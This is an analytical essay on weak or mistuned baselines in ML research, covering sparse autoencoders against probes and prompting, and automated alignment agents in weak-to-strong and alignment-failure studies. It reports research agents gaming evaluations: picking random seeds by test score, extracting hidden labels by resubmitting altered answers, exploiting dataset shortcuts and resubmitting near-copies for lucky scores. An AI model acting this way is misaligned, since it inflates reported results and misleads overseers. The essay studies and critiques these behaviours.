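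In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave base models up to 1,024 tries per problem and found that they could solve nearly all of MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. They infer that common training methods mostly make existing solutions more likely instead of finding new ones. The AIME result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A model that reliably gives an answer it used to find only occasionally is still much better for someone who asks a question once.

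Reinforcement learning has produced large, real gains in frontier models, and Hochlehnert and colleagues describe reasoning as central to nearly all of these models. Some gains remain under stricter comparisons at that scale. Wu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, its successor trained by reinforcement learning, on factual questions. R1 declined to answer far fewer questions, which can raise a score by itself, but on the questions both models attempted, accuracy was still higher for R1 (34.6%) than for V3 (27.5%).

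## Sparse autoencoders against prompting and linear probes

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, sometimes left out the obvious baseline, which the reasoning papers had included but tested badly. From 2023 on, many of them worked on sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into separate concepts, and they mostly compared each new version with earlier ones. In 2025 several teams compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better. Later work suggests that one of these teams had used the sparse autoencoders badly.

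### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents every token of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated concepts. Many researchers think that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of the activations, and that a model can store more concepts than it has activations because the directions are nearly at right angles.

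A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that looks for these directions. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild x from them. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the two steps are

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)
x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i,

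where d_i is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i |d_i|.

The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature strengths, so most of them are zero for any given token. Suppose λ = 1 and the directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If a feature would need a strength of 3 to reconstruct its share of x exactly, the loss is lowest at 2.5. If it would need only 0.4, the loss is lowest at zero and the feature stays off. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

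Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the network should learn. After training, a person or another language model labels each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. Templeton and her co-authors trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

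Researchers have tested sparse autoencoder features for detecting concepts, by reading the strength of a concept's feature, and for steering the model, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Strengthening a feature for a bridge, for example, made a chatbot bring the bridge into its answers.

### Why alignment researchers wanted them

Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and dangerous content. If such features were reliable, developers could use them to detect deception inside a model, and perhaps suppress it, instead of relying on what the model writes. They might also find worrying concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The researchers warned against reading too much into the features' existence, because a model that represents the idea of lying is not necessarily lying.

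Much simpler tools than sparse autoencoders exist for concepts that someone can name in advance. A linear probe computes a score w · x + b from the activations x, with w and b fitted to labelled examples. The difference-in-means vector, which is simpler still, is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It works for both detection and steering. One can also steer a model by asking for the concept in the prompt.

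### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods at two layers each of Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts drawn from the labels of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which later reused the test, gives examples. Steered towards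 alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. It scored 2, 2 and 1, for a final score of 1.5. Steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended Beijing and got a final score of 0.

| Average over four layers | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
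| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (new in AxBench) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. The difference-in-means vector beat sparse autoencoders at both detection and steering, but its lead in steering was small, and both methods steered far worse than prompting. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the sparse autoencoder, so a baseline that is strong for one task can be weak for the other.

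The last two rows suggest that much of the weak detection result came from a poor choice of feature. Wu and colleagues first used the feature whose automatic label had supplied the concept. When they instead used the training examples to pick the feature that best separated the two kinds of text, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the difference-in-means vector. Steering did not improve. They acknowledge that the automatic labels are often shallow and that this explains at least part of the poor performance.

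### Choosing features that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a reason why better detection did not lead to better steering. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly change the words the model produces, and few do both. One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school" over and over.

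Arad and her co-authors therefore gave each feature an output score. They strengthened the feature once on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely the words associated with its direction became. They then dropped low-scoring features and repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
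| Sparse autoencoder, rerun with high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from comparing their filtered scores with the AxBench scores. But their own rerun scored much higher than AxBench even before filtering, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judging model is unstable. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The other methods might also have scored higher under the same conditions, but Arad and colleagues did not rerun them.

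Filtering also limits the average to concepts whose features steer well, while the other methods were tested on all 500. The filter may drop the feature for a concept that someone needs.

Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the automatic labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

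Steering with these features on Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, and matched it on several forums, but fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their procedure on one layer and seven of the forums, and it also worked on a second layer and the remaining four forums. However, they had little success steering another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each. This is unlikely to explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues state that they too chose the strength separately for every concept. The choice of features is a better explanation, since the features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with the original automatic labels.

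AxBench therefore seems to have understated what sparse autoencoders can do. Here the new method was the mistuned one, as with the diversification technique xQuAD, which looked useless on strong rankings until other researchers tuned it. How to choose features is still unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests several tasks and steering methods and reports that the usual practice, choosing the features that correlate best with the desired behaviour, is not the best choice on any of them.

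### What the added labels change

The new results do not show that sparse autoencoders beat the simple baselines under equal conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which measured it on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with their own topics than with the AxBench labels, so their topics were easier at least for prompting, and LoRA might have scored higher with them too. The copied score leaves the comparison uncertain, as in metric learning.

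Their procedure also needs labelled posts, although a main attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they find concepts without labels. Using labels is fair in one sense, because the supervised methods in AxBench also had them. But anyone with posts tagged "baseball" can compute a difference-in-means vector from them in seconds. Jørgensen and Hansen did not include the natural baseline, which is that vector computed from the same posts and tested on the same 50 topics.

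Selecting the best 50 pairs narrows the result further. AxBench measured how well a typical labelled feature steers, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well the best-matched features do. Their result matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a feature represents what its label describes, which steering tests directly, than to a developer who wants to change one behaviour.

### Probing on 113 datasets

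Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied detection in more depth. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

The baselines were logistic regression on the activations, logistic regression on a few principal components of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The hyperparameters for each were chosen from ten settings. The sparse autoencoder probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers.

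Simple probes should do well with plenty of clean data, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried four conditions in which they expected a short list of meaningful features to help:

- between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- one answer making up as little as 5% of the examples
- up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- test data that differed from the training data, for example in another language

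For the first two conditions and for ordinary data, the researchers chose the probe with the best validation score, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines plus the sparse autoencoder probes. They then compared the test scores of the two choices. This measures what the sparse autoencoder probes add for someone who already has the baselines.

On ordinary data, the procedure picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. With few examples or unbalanced answers, it picked one for up to 40 tasks, without a meaningful gain. In the other two conditions, the validation data could not guide the choice, so the paper compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

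A feature that recognised the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all, so it represented some English words rather than the idea of a living room.

The tuning was slightly uneven. Kantamneni and colleagues worked at the layer where the baselines did best, which may have favoured the baselines. They also chose the type of sparse autoencoder by its average test score, which favoured the autoencoders. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They concede that better sparse autoencoder probes may exist, and ask researchers who look for them to put the same effort into the baselines.

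### A gain that depended on pooling

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had earlier reported a result more favourable to sparse autoencoders in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). In their preliminary experiments, probes on sparse autoencoder features slightly outperformed probes on raw activations. The feature probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and the baseline probes did the same with each raw activation number.

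That treats the two sides identically but suits only one of them. A feature's maximum indicates whether a concept came up anywhere in the text. A single activation number has no such meaning, so its maximum says little, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works poorly. They built a better one, which learns where in the text to look:

score = Σ a_t (v · x_t), with weights a_t proportional to exp(q · x_t),

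where x_t is the activation at token t, and training finds both q and v. Sparse autoencoder probes that read only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over the text raised this to 19.6%, as long as the baselines still read only the last token. With the new baseline included, it fell to 8.7%. Bricken and colleagues had called raw activations "a strong baseline" and had themselves suggested learned pooling of this kind as a possible improvement for both sides.

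Kantamneni and Engels wanted sparse autoencoders to win, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they report that promising results kept disappearing throughout their project once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published similar results from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They tested the probes on different jailbreaks from those used in training.

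The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Probes on several sparse autoencoder features did almost as well on familiar data but worse on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected a probe with a few meaningful features to do better there, because a linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in all the activations. Retraining the sparse autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse when it read the autoencoders' reconstructed activations instead of the originals, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

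The baseline was so close to perfect that sparse autoencoders could at best have tied it. The test is still informative because they fell short on a task that matters for safety, even though the people running it knew the method well and had reason to want it to succeed. The test is not fully independent of the 113-dataset study, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

This experiment, along with AxBench, Kantamneni's study and a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, led Smith and his co-authors to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They also suggested that the field had invested too much in the method, but they kept it for exploring data and unexplained model behaviour.

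### Why the simple baseline was missing

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers could not check a sparse autoencoder's features directly. They relied on substitutes such as reconstruction error, which does not apply to linear probes. A paper could therefore report progress by beating the previous sparse autoencoder without comparing against a linear probe, even though probes already existed and were easy to run. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant.

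Some of the substitute measures were also unreliable. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) audited six measures in the standard test suite. At some settings, two of them gave lower scores the longer a sparse autoencoder trained. The most reliable measure, based on Kantamneni's 113 datasets, still separated variants of one design poorly.

### Performance and understanding

The negative results concern tasks in which someone names a concept and then tries to detect it or steer a model toward it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has named, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Prompts and linear probes cannot find these concepts because someone has to specify the concept first.

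Prompting is the right baseline for a developer who wants a model to stop flattering users, even though prompting benefits from the model's extensive training in following instructions and sparse autoencoders do not. A researcher may instead want to know how the model represents flattery. A successful prompt does not explain this, so a sparse autoencoder has not failed for the researcher's purpose if prompting beats it.

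Sparse autoencoders should also be compared with baselines when they are used to find flaws in datasets. Smith's team noticed through a sparse autoencoder feature that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, so a probe could have relied on questions to identify them. Kantamneni's team found a feature that flagged ungrammatical sentences labelled as correct in a well-known grammar dataset, but logistic regression flagged them too. In another dataset, a feature revealed that machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. The texts that scored highest with logistic regression showed the same pattern. Logistic regression could therefore have been used to find both problems, though the sparse autoencoder was more convenient.

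A control for the features themselves is harder to design. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The researchers also compared sparse autoencoders with random baselines, which serve a similar purpose to random rewards in reasoning research. If a random baseline produces features that seem just as meaningful, a plausible label is weak evidence that training found a concept the model uses.

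## Weak-to-strong supervision: AI agents against baselines tuned by two researchers

An Anthropic study from April 2026 compared people with AI agents, whereas in the earlier cases people ran both sides of the comparison. Two researchers spent a week tuning known methods for an alignment problem, and nine research agents then reached a score more than four times as high. The agents had more hours, more freedom and unlimited access to test scores, so it is hard to tell how much of their lead came from better ideas.

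### Training on a weaker model's labels

Developers train chat models partly on human judgements about which of two replies is better. This may stop working once models produce work that people cannot judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying the problem in advance by putting a small model in the human's place.

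Researchers train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labels new examples, getting some of them wrong, and the researchers train a larger model, the strong student, on those labels alone. The student may learn to repeat the teacher's mistakes. But it can also do better than the teacher, because it acquired much of the relevant knowledge in pretraining and needs the labels mainly to learn which task to do.

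Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language-processing tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. On the preference data used for ChatGPT, students usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

### Performance gap recovered

The share of the difference that a method makes up is its performance gap recovered, or PGR:

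PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Both reference points are scores of trained models, so both are baselines that someone has to tune. Suppose the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80. A method that raises the student's score to 70 has a PGR of 10/20, or 0.50. If poor tuning lowers the ceiling to 75, the same method has a PGR of 10/15, or 0.67.

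Such errors matter more when the gap is smaller. With a gap of 20 points, one extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one teacher solved 11.6% of a set of mathematics problems and the ceiling was 12.6%, so one extra point would add 1 to the PGR. On a sentence-completion test, the same teacher scored 89.4%, above the ceiling of 89.1%, which made the PGR meaningless.

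The ceiling is not a true upper limit either. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested ways to use weak labels to train reward models, which predict the reply that people prefer. On data like its training data, the best method scored on average 0.11 points above the strong model trained on correct labels. On other preference data, it scored 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels for those data. The weak labels caused only 0.23 points of that shortfall, and the change of dataset caused the rest. A method's PGR on unfamiliar data can therefore depend heavily on which data the researchers used to train the ceiling.

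A new method can also include a general improvement that would raise the ceiling as well as the student's performance. In their reward-modelling results, Burns and colleagues' best method gave the student extra training on the text of the data, without labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

### Two researchers and nine agents

Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues (not the Wen and Qiu of the optimizer studies) wrote the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and their student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Each training run took less than two hours. They built three yes-or-no tasks, each with one test set similar to the training data and one that differed from it.

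| Task | Training data and similar test data | Different test data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chat replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking mathematics solutions | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Checking programs | Easier TACO problems | Harder TACO problems |

The comparison between people and agents used only the chat task. Wen and colleagues saved the mathematics and coding tasks for later checks because the agents found ways to solve them without learning from the teacher.

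On the human side, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training on all of the teacher's labels, as Burns and colleagues had done
- training only on the labels about which the teacher was confident
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the strong model's own answers instead of the teacher's
- critic training, in which the strong model learns by reinforcement learning to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

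They also tried asking the untrained strong model directly, with a highly optimized prompt that Anthropic had used for its own base models. The best PGR was 0.23.

The AI agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, the code for the baselines and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings on a forum and decided for themselves what to try. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. Their best PGR was 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

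Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The one that scored 0.93 starts by looking for a pattern in the student's activations that separates better replies from worse ones. It needs no labels for this, because a sound verdict should reverse when the two replies swap places. The method gives more weight in training to examples where the pattern's verdict matches the teacher's label. After a round of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make the student's verdicts more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places. It repeats the whole process with 16 seeds and combines the resulting students' predictions.

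This is a legitimate solution, since no step uses a correct label. But the agents used test scores to develop it, as they did with all their methods.

### How the conditions differed

| | Two authors | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, 800 hours combined |
| Job | Tune four published methods | Invent, test and tune any method |
| Help | Earlier papers | Baseline code, suggested directions and each other's findings |
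| Scored submissions | Not reported | Unlimited |
| Selection by test score | Not reported | Yes |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

If the two authors worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. This ratio is rough, because an agent's hours may include waiting for training runs that a person would leave running overnight. Wen and colleagues do not report how much compute the two authors used or how many configurations they tried.

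The agents' freedom to invent new methods probably matters more than the difference in hours. Wen and colleagues write that the agents "outperform human researchers", but the two authors were preparing baselines, and nobody asked them to invent a better method. The comparison is therefore between new methods and old ones, and does not show what two people with the same freedom would have found.

The agents' result also reflects some human judgement, because people wrote the list of starting directions. In a second run, nine agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, they still reached almost three times the human baseline, which puts their PGR a little under 0.7. The suggested directions may account for more than a third of the agents' lead over the human baseline, although this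 estimate comes from one run of each kind.

Wen and colleagues report the two researchers' PGR on the same test sets as the agents', but neither they nor Anthropic say how often the researchers looked at test scores or whether the researchers used those scores to choose settings. If the researchers chose settings on other data, only the agents had the advantage of selecting on the test sets. If both sides selected on the test sets, the agents still had many more chances to do so.

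### Were the human baselines weak or mistuned?

The 0.23 is not obviously too low. Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% on preference data by training on all the teacher's labels, although with different models. Two of the study's authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, also knew the subject well, having co-written the 2023 paper. The study does not identify which two authors did the tuning.

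Still, two known alternatives do not appear by name among the four tuned methods. One is an extra loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. In 2023 it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80 for the smallest teacher and largest student. The other is the extra training on unlabelled text, which was the most successful addition for reward modelling.

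One of the agents' methods gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it closely resembles a baseline. It trains the student for two epochs on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then for three epochs on all the examples at half the learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68. The baseline, which trains only on confident labels, reached at most 0.23 with the two researchers' tuning. The second stage may help a lot, or the researchers may have missed good settings for the baseline. Selection on test scores may also have inflated the 0.68. Running the baseline with the agent's first-stage settings would help separate these explanations.

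Some parts of the agents' methods could improve the baselines too. Combining 16 students usually gives better predictions than using one, whatever the training method, just as joining four models did in metric learning. Judging each pair of replies in both orders would also be easy to add. Wen and colleagues do not report a baseline with either, so it is unknown how much of the 0.93 depends on the more original steps.

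A poorly tuned ceiling, however, cannot explain why the agents beat the baselines, because both PGRs are calculated with the same ceiling. Suppose again that the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80. PGRs of 0.23 and 0.97 then mean the students score 64.6 and 79.4. If better tuning raised the ceiling to 85, the same scores would give PGRs of 0.18 and 0.78. The agents would still be ahead by the same ratio, but they would no longer have closed almost the whole gap between teacher and ceiling.

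### What selection on test scores can add

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited submissions, "essentially our test set is a validation set". In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the version with the best test score and used it to train the next generation of models.

Suppose that the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points and that changing the seed moves a student's accuracy by about one point (one standard deviation). The best of 100 seeds would then score about 2.5 points above the average, which adds 0.13 to the PGR. The agents' lead of 0.74 corresponds to almost 15 points, so lucky seeds alone are very unlikely to explain most of it, unless the scores were far noisier than this. Repeating the selection over several generations could add more, because each chosen model passes on information from the test scores, but Wen and colleagues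 do not measure this effect.

Burns and colleagues measured how much one kind of selection raised the PGR. When they used the correct test labels only to decide when to stop training, the PGR rose by about 0.05 on preference data. On language tasks, it was 0.15 higher than with training to the end and 0.10 higher than with stopping by the teacher's labels. They also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later.

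Some agents also extracted labels from the server. An agent can change its answer to one test question and resubmit with the rest unchanged. If the PGR rises, the new answer is correct. The agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 20-point gap, each additional correct answer adds 0.005 to the PGR, so five could add at most 0.025. But an agent with enough submissions could use the same method to find every label.

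The agents' later progress is hard to interpret for the same reason. At first, their methods became more complicated as the PGR rose, but later the PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed. Either better hyperparameters or picking lucky seeds would produce this pattern.

Agents in other experiments have also exploited noisy scores. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs similar groups of Claude agents, describes such cases in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In one, an agent decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies of its solution in a row. In another, where a language model judged a blog post, all the agents ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky score. A commenter on the Arcadia post had told Claude that only a separate, hidden test set counted, but Claude still spent the last 13 of its 20 submissions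 on different seeds for one algorithm. These cases suggest that the seed selection in the April study was not an isolated incident, though they do not replicate the study.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was very low, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. A better solution is to let agents submit freely and then score the final method once on a fresh test set. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did part of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by keeping one benchmark hidden from their agents.

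### Transfer to mathematics, code and a production model

The best evidence that the gain is real comes from applying the methods to other tasks, because test scores on chat replies cannot directly inflate a score on mathematics or code. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task and allowed new hyperparameter values, but no changes to the methods themselves.

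| PGR | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

On mathematics, the best method did almost as well as on chat, where it scored 0.97. On code, it scored about twice as high as the best human-tuned baseline, a lead of roughly 0.24, which is a third of its lead on chat. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's answers from before its training, and those were much less accurate on code. Wen and colleagues do not report how many settings they tried in these transfers or whether they used test scores to choose them.

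Both tasks also contain shortcuts, which other agents had exploited. On mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. On code, one agent worked out which programs came from the same language model and which models were more often right, while others ran the programs against tests. Some methods that used such patterns also did well on test data that differed from the training data, so good scores on that data do not rule out a shortcut. The transferred methods came from the chat task, so they were probably not designed to exploit these shortcuts. But a method that strengthens whatever pattern the student finds most consistent might still pick one up by accident.

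Anthropic reports detecting and disqualifying the entries that exploited shortcuts on mathematics and code. It does not say whether it also removed chat results that depended on seed selection, which is harder to separate from ordinary tuning.

The production test was less encouraging. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and a different set of preferences between chat replies. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own predictions, and corrects the labels accordingly. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the model's predictions poorly, because they only had it choose A or B without reasoning first.

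Anthropic's summary calls the method tested in production the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78 on the chat task. They report no production test of the method that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a critical press account, repeats that the winning method failed in production. One unsuccessful trial of a lower-scoring method is weaker evidence than this account suggests, but the agents' methods still have no demonstrated benefit on a production model.

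### How much unequal effort can explain

Anthropic draws two conclusions from the study, and unequal effort affects them differently. The first is that agents can find methods that work much better than the tuned baselines on these small models. The 0.94 on mathematics supports this, and ordinary variation between random seeds is too small to explain the lead on chat. The true lead could still be well below 0.74, given the omitted methods, the selection on test scores and the much smaller lead on code.

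The other conclusion, that agents outperform human researchers, has much less support. The agents had about seven times as many hours, started from the human side's code and could try any approach. The result still matters to someone deciding how to spend a research budget, because agents are easy to copy, and at about $22 per hour a large search may be affordable even if each agent is a worse researcher than a person.

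PGR also cannot measure everything that needs to be assessed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute cite the April study as an example of agents optimizing alignment metrics. They argue that people still have to judge, at this stage, whether agents are improving the metric without improving what it stands for, and how far the results hold outside the experiment. They also argue that human judgement on such questions is often unreliable.

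A fairly cheap experiment would show how much of the lead comes from tuning. Agents could spend 112 hours tuning only the four published methods, for about $2,500 at the study's hourly rate, and their final choices could then be tested once on new data. If the old methods scored well above 0.23, the human baseline was mistuned; otherwise, the lead more likely came from the new methods. Wen and colleagues have released their code, datasets and baselines, but nobody appears to have published this experiment or an independent rerun of the original one.

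## Ten alignment failures: AI agents against one-shot human proposals

In the April study, two people tuned known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. In a follow-up from August 2026, people could propose any method but could not test or tune it. Chen and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, and collected 30 proposals from 28 researchers for comparison. The agents' methods clearly improved the models, and for each of the seven kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers worked on, the best agent method beat the best human proposal. But the study does not show whether the agents' methods beat a standard published method tuned with the same effort.

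### How the agents worked

Sycophancy here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user, and deception means responding to pressure in a prompt by stating something the model otherwise treats as false. Prompt injection means obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output. The other failures are jailbreaks, power seeking, reward hacking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, Chen and colleagues considered a few models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and picked the one with the most room to improve.

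After other agents had surveyed the literature, five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared results and code. They never saw the test questions, but their briefing named the benchmarks and gave a hint for improving each score. A monitoring model read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

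### The score and the capability check

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes:

share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score).

If training raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The formula resembles the "performance gap recovered" in the April study, but the upper end is no longer a ceiling model's score, so nobody can inflate the result by tuning that model badly.

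The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. If a method makes no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This stops agents from specializing in one benchmark, but it heavily penalizes a first attempt, which may work well on two benchmarks and narrowly miss on the third.

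A method also scores zero if it damages the model's general abilities too much. The capability check uses 300 knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A method fails if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lies entirely below the untrained model's.

With so few questions, the check detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents' reported methods lowered the IFEval score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the method for reward hacking also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. An agent could weaken a method that narrowly failed and try again, which the researchers could not do.

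### Results against the untrained model and the human proposals

The scores below come from the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. The human column includes ideas that failed the capability check if the paper gives their safety scores.

| Share of the gap closed | Agents' best method | Best human idea | Number of human ideas |
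|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% | 5 |
| Deception | 82% | 68% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 15% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% | 7 |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 4 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | – | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% | 1 |
| Hallucination | 40% | – | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | – | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 4 |

Beating the untrained model shows that a method changes the model's behaviour, but not that the method is new or better than existing ones, since any published technique that works at all should do the same. The baseline is still sound here because the model was scored with the same procedure before and after training, unlike in some of the reasoning papers.

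### Evidence that the improvement is real

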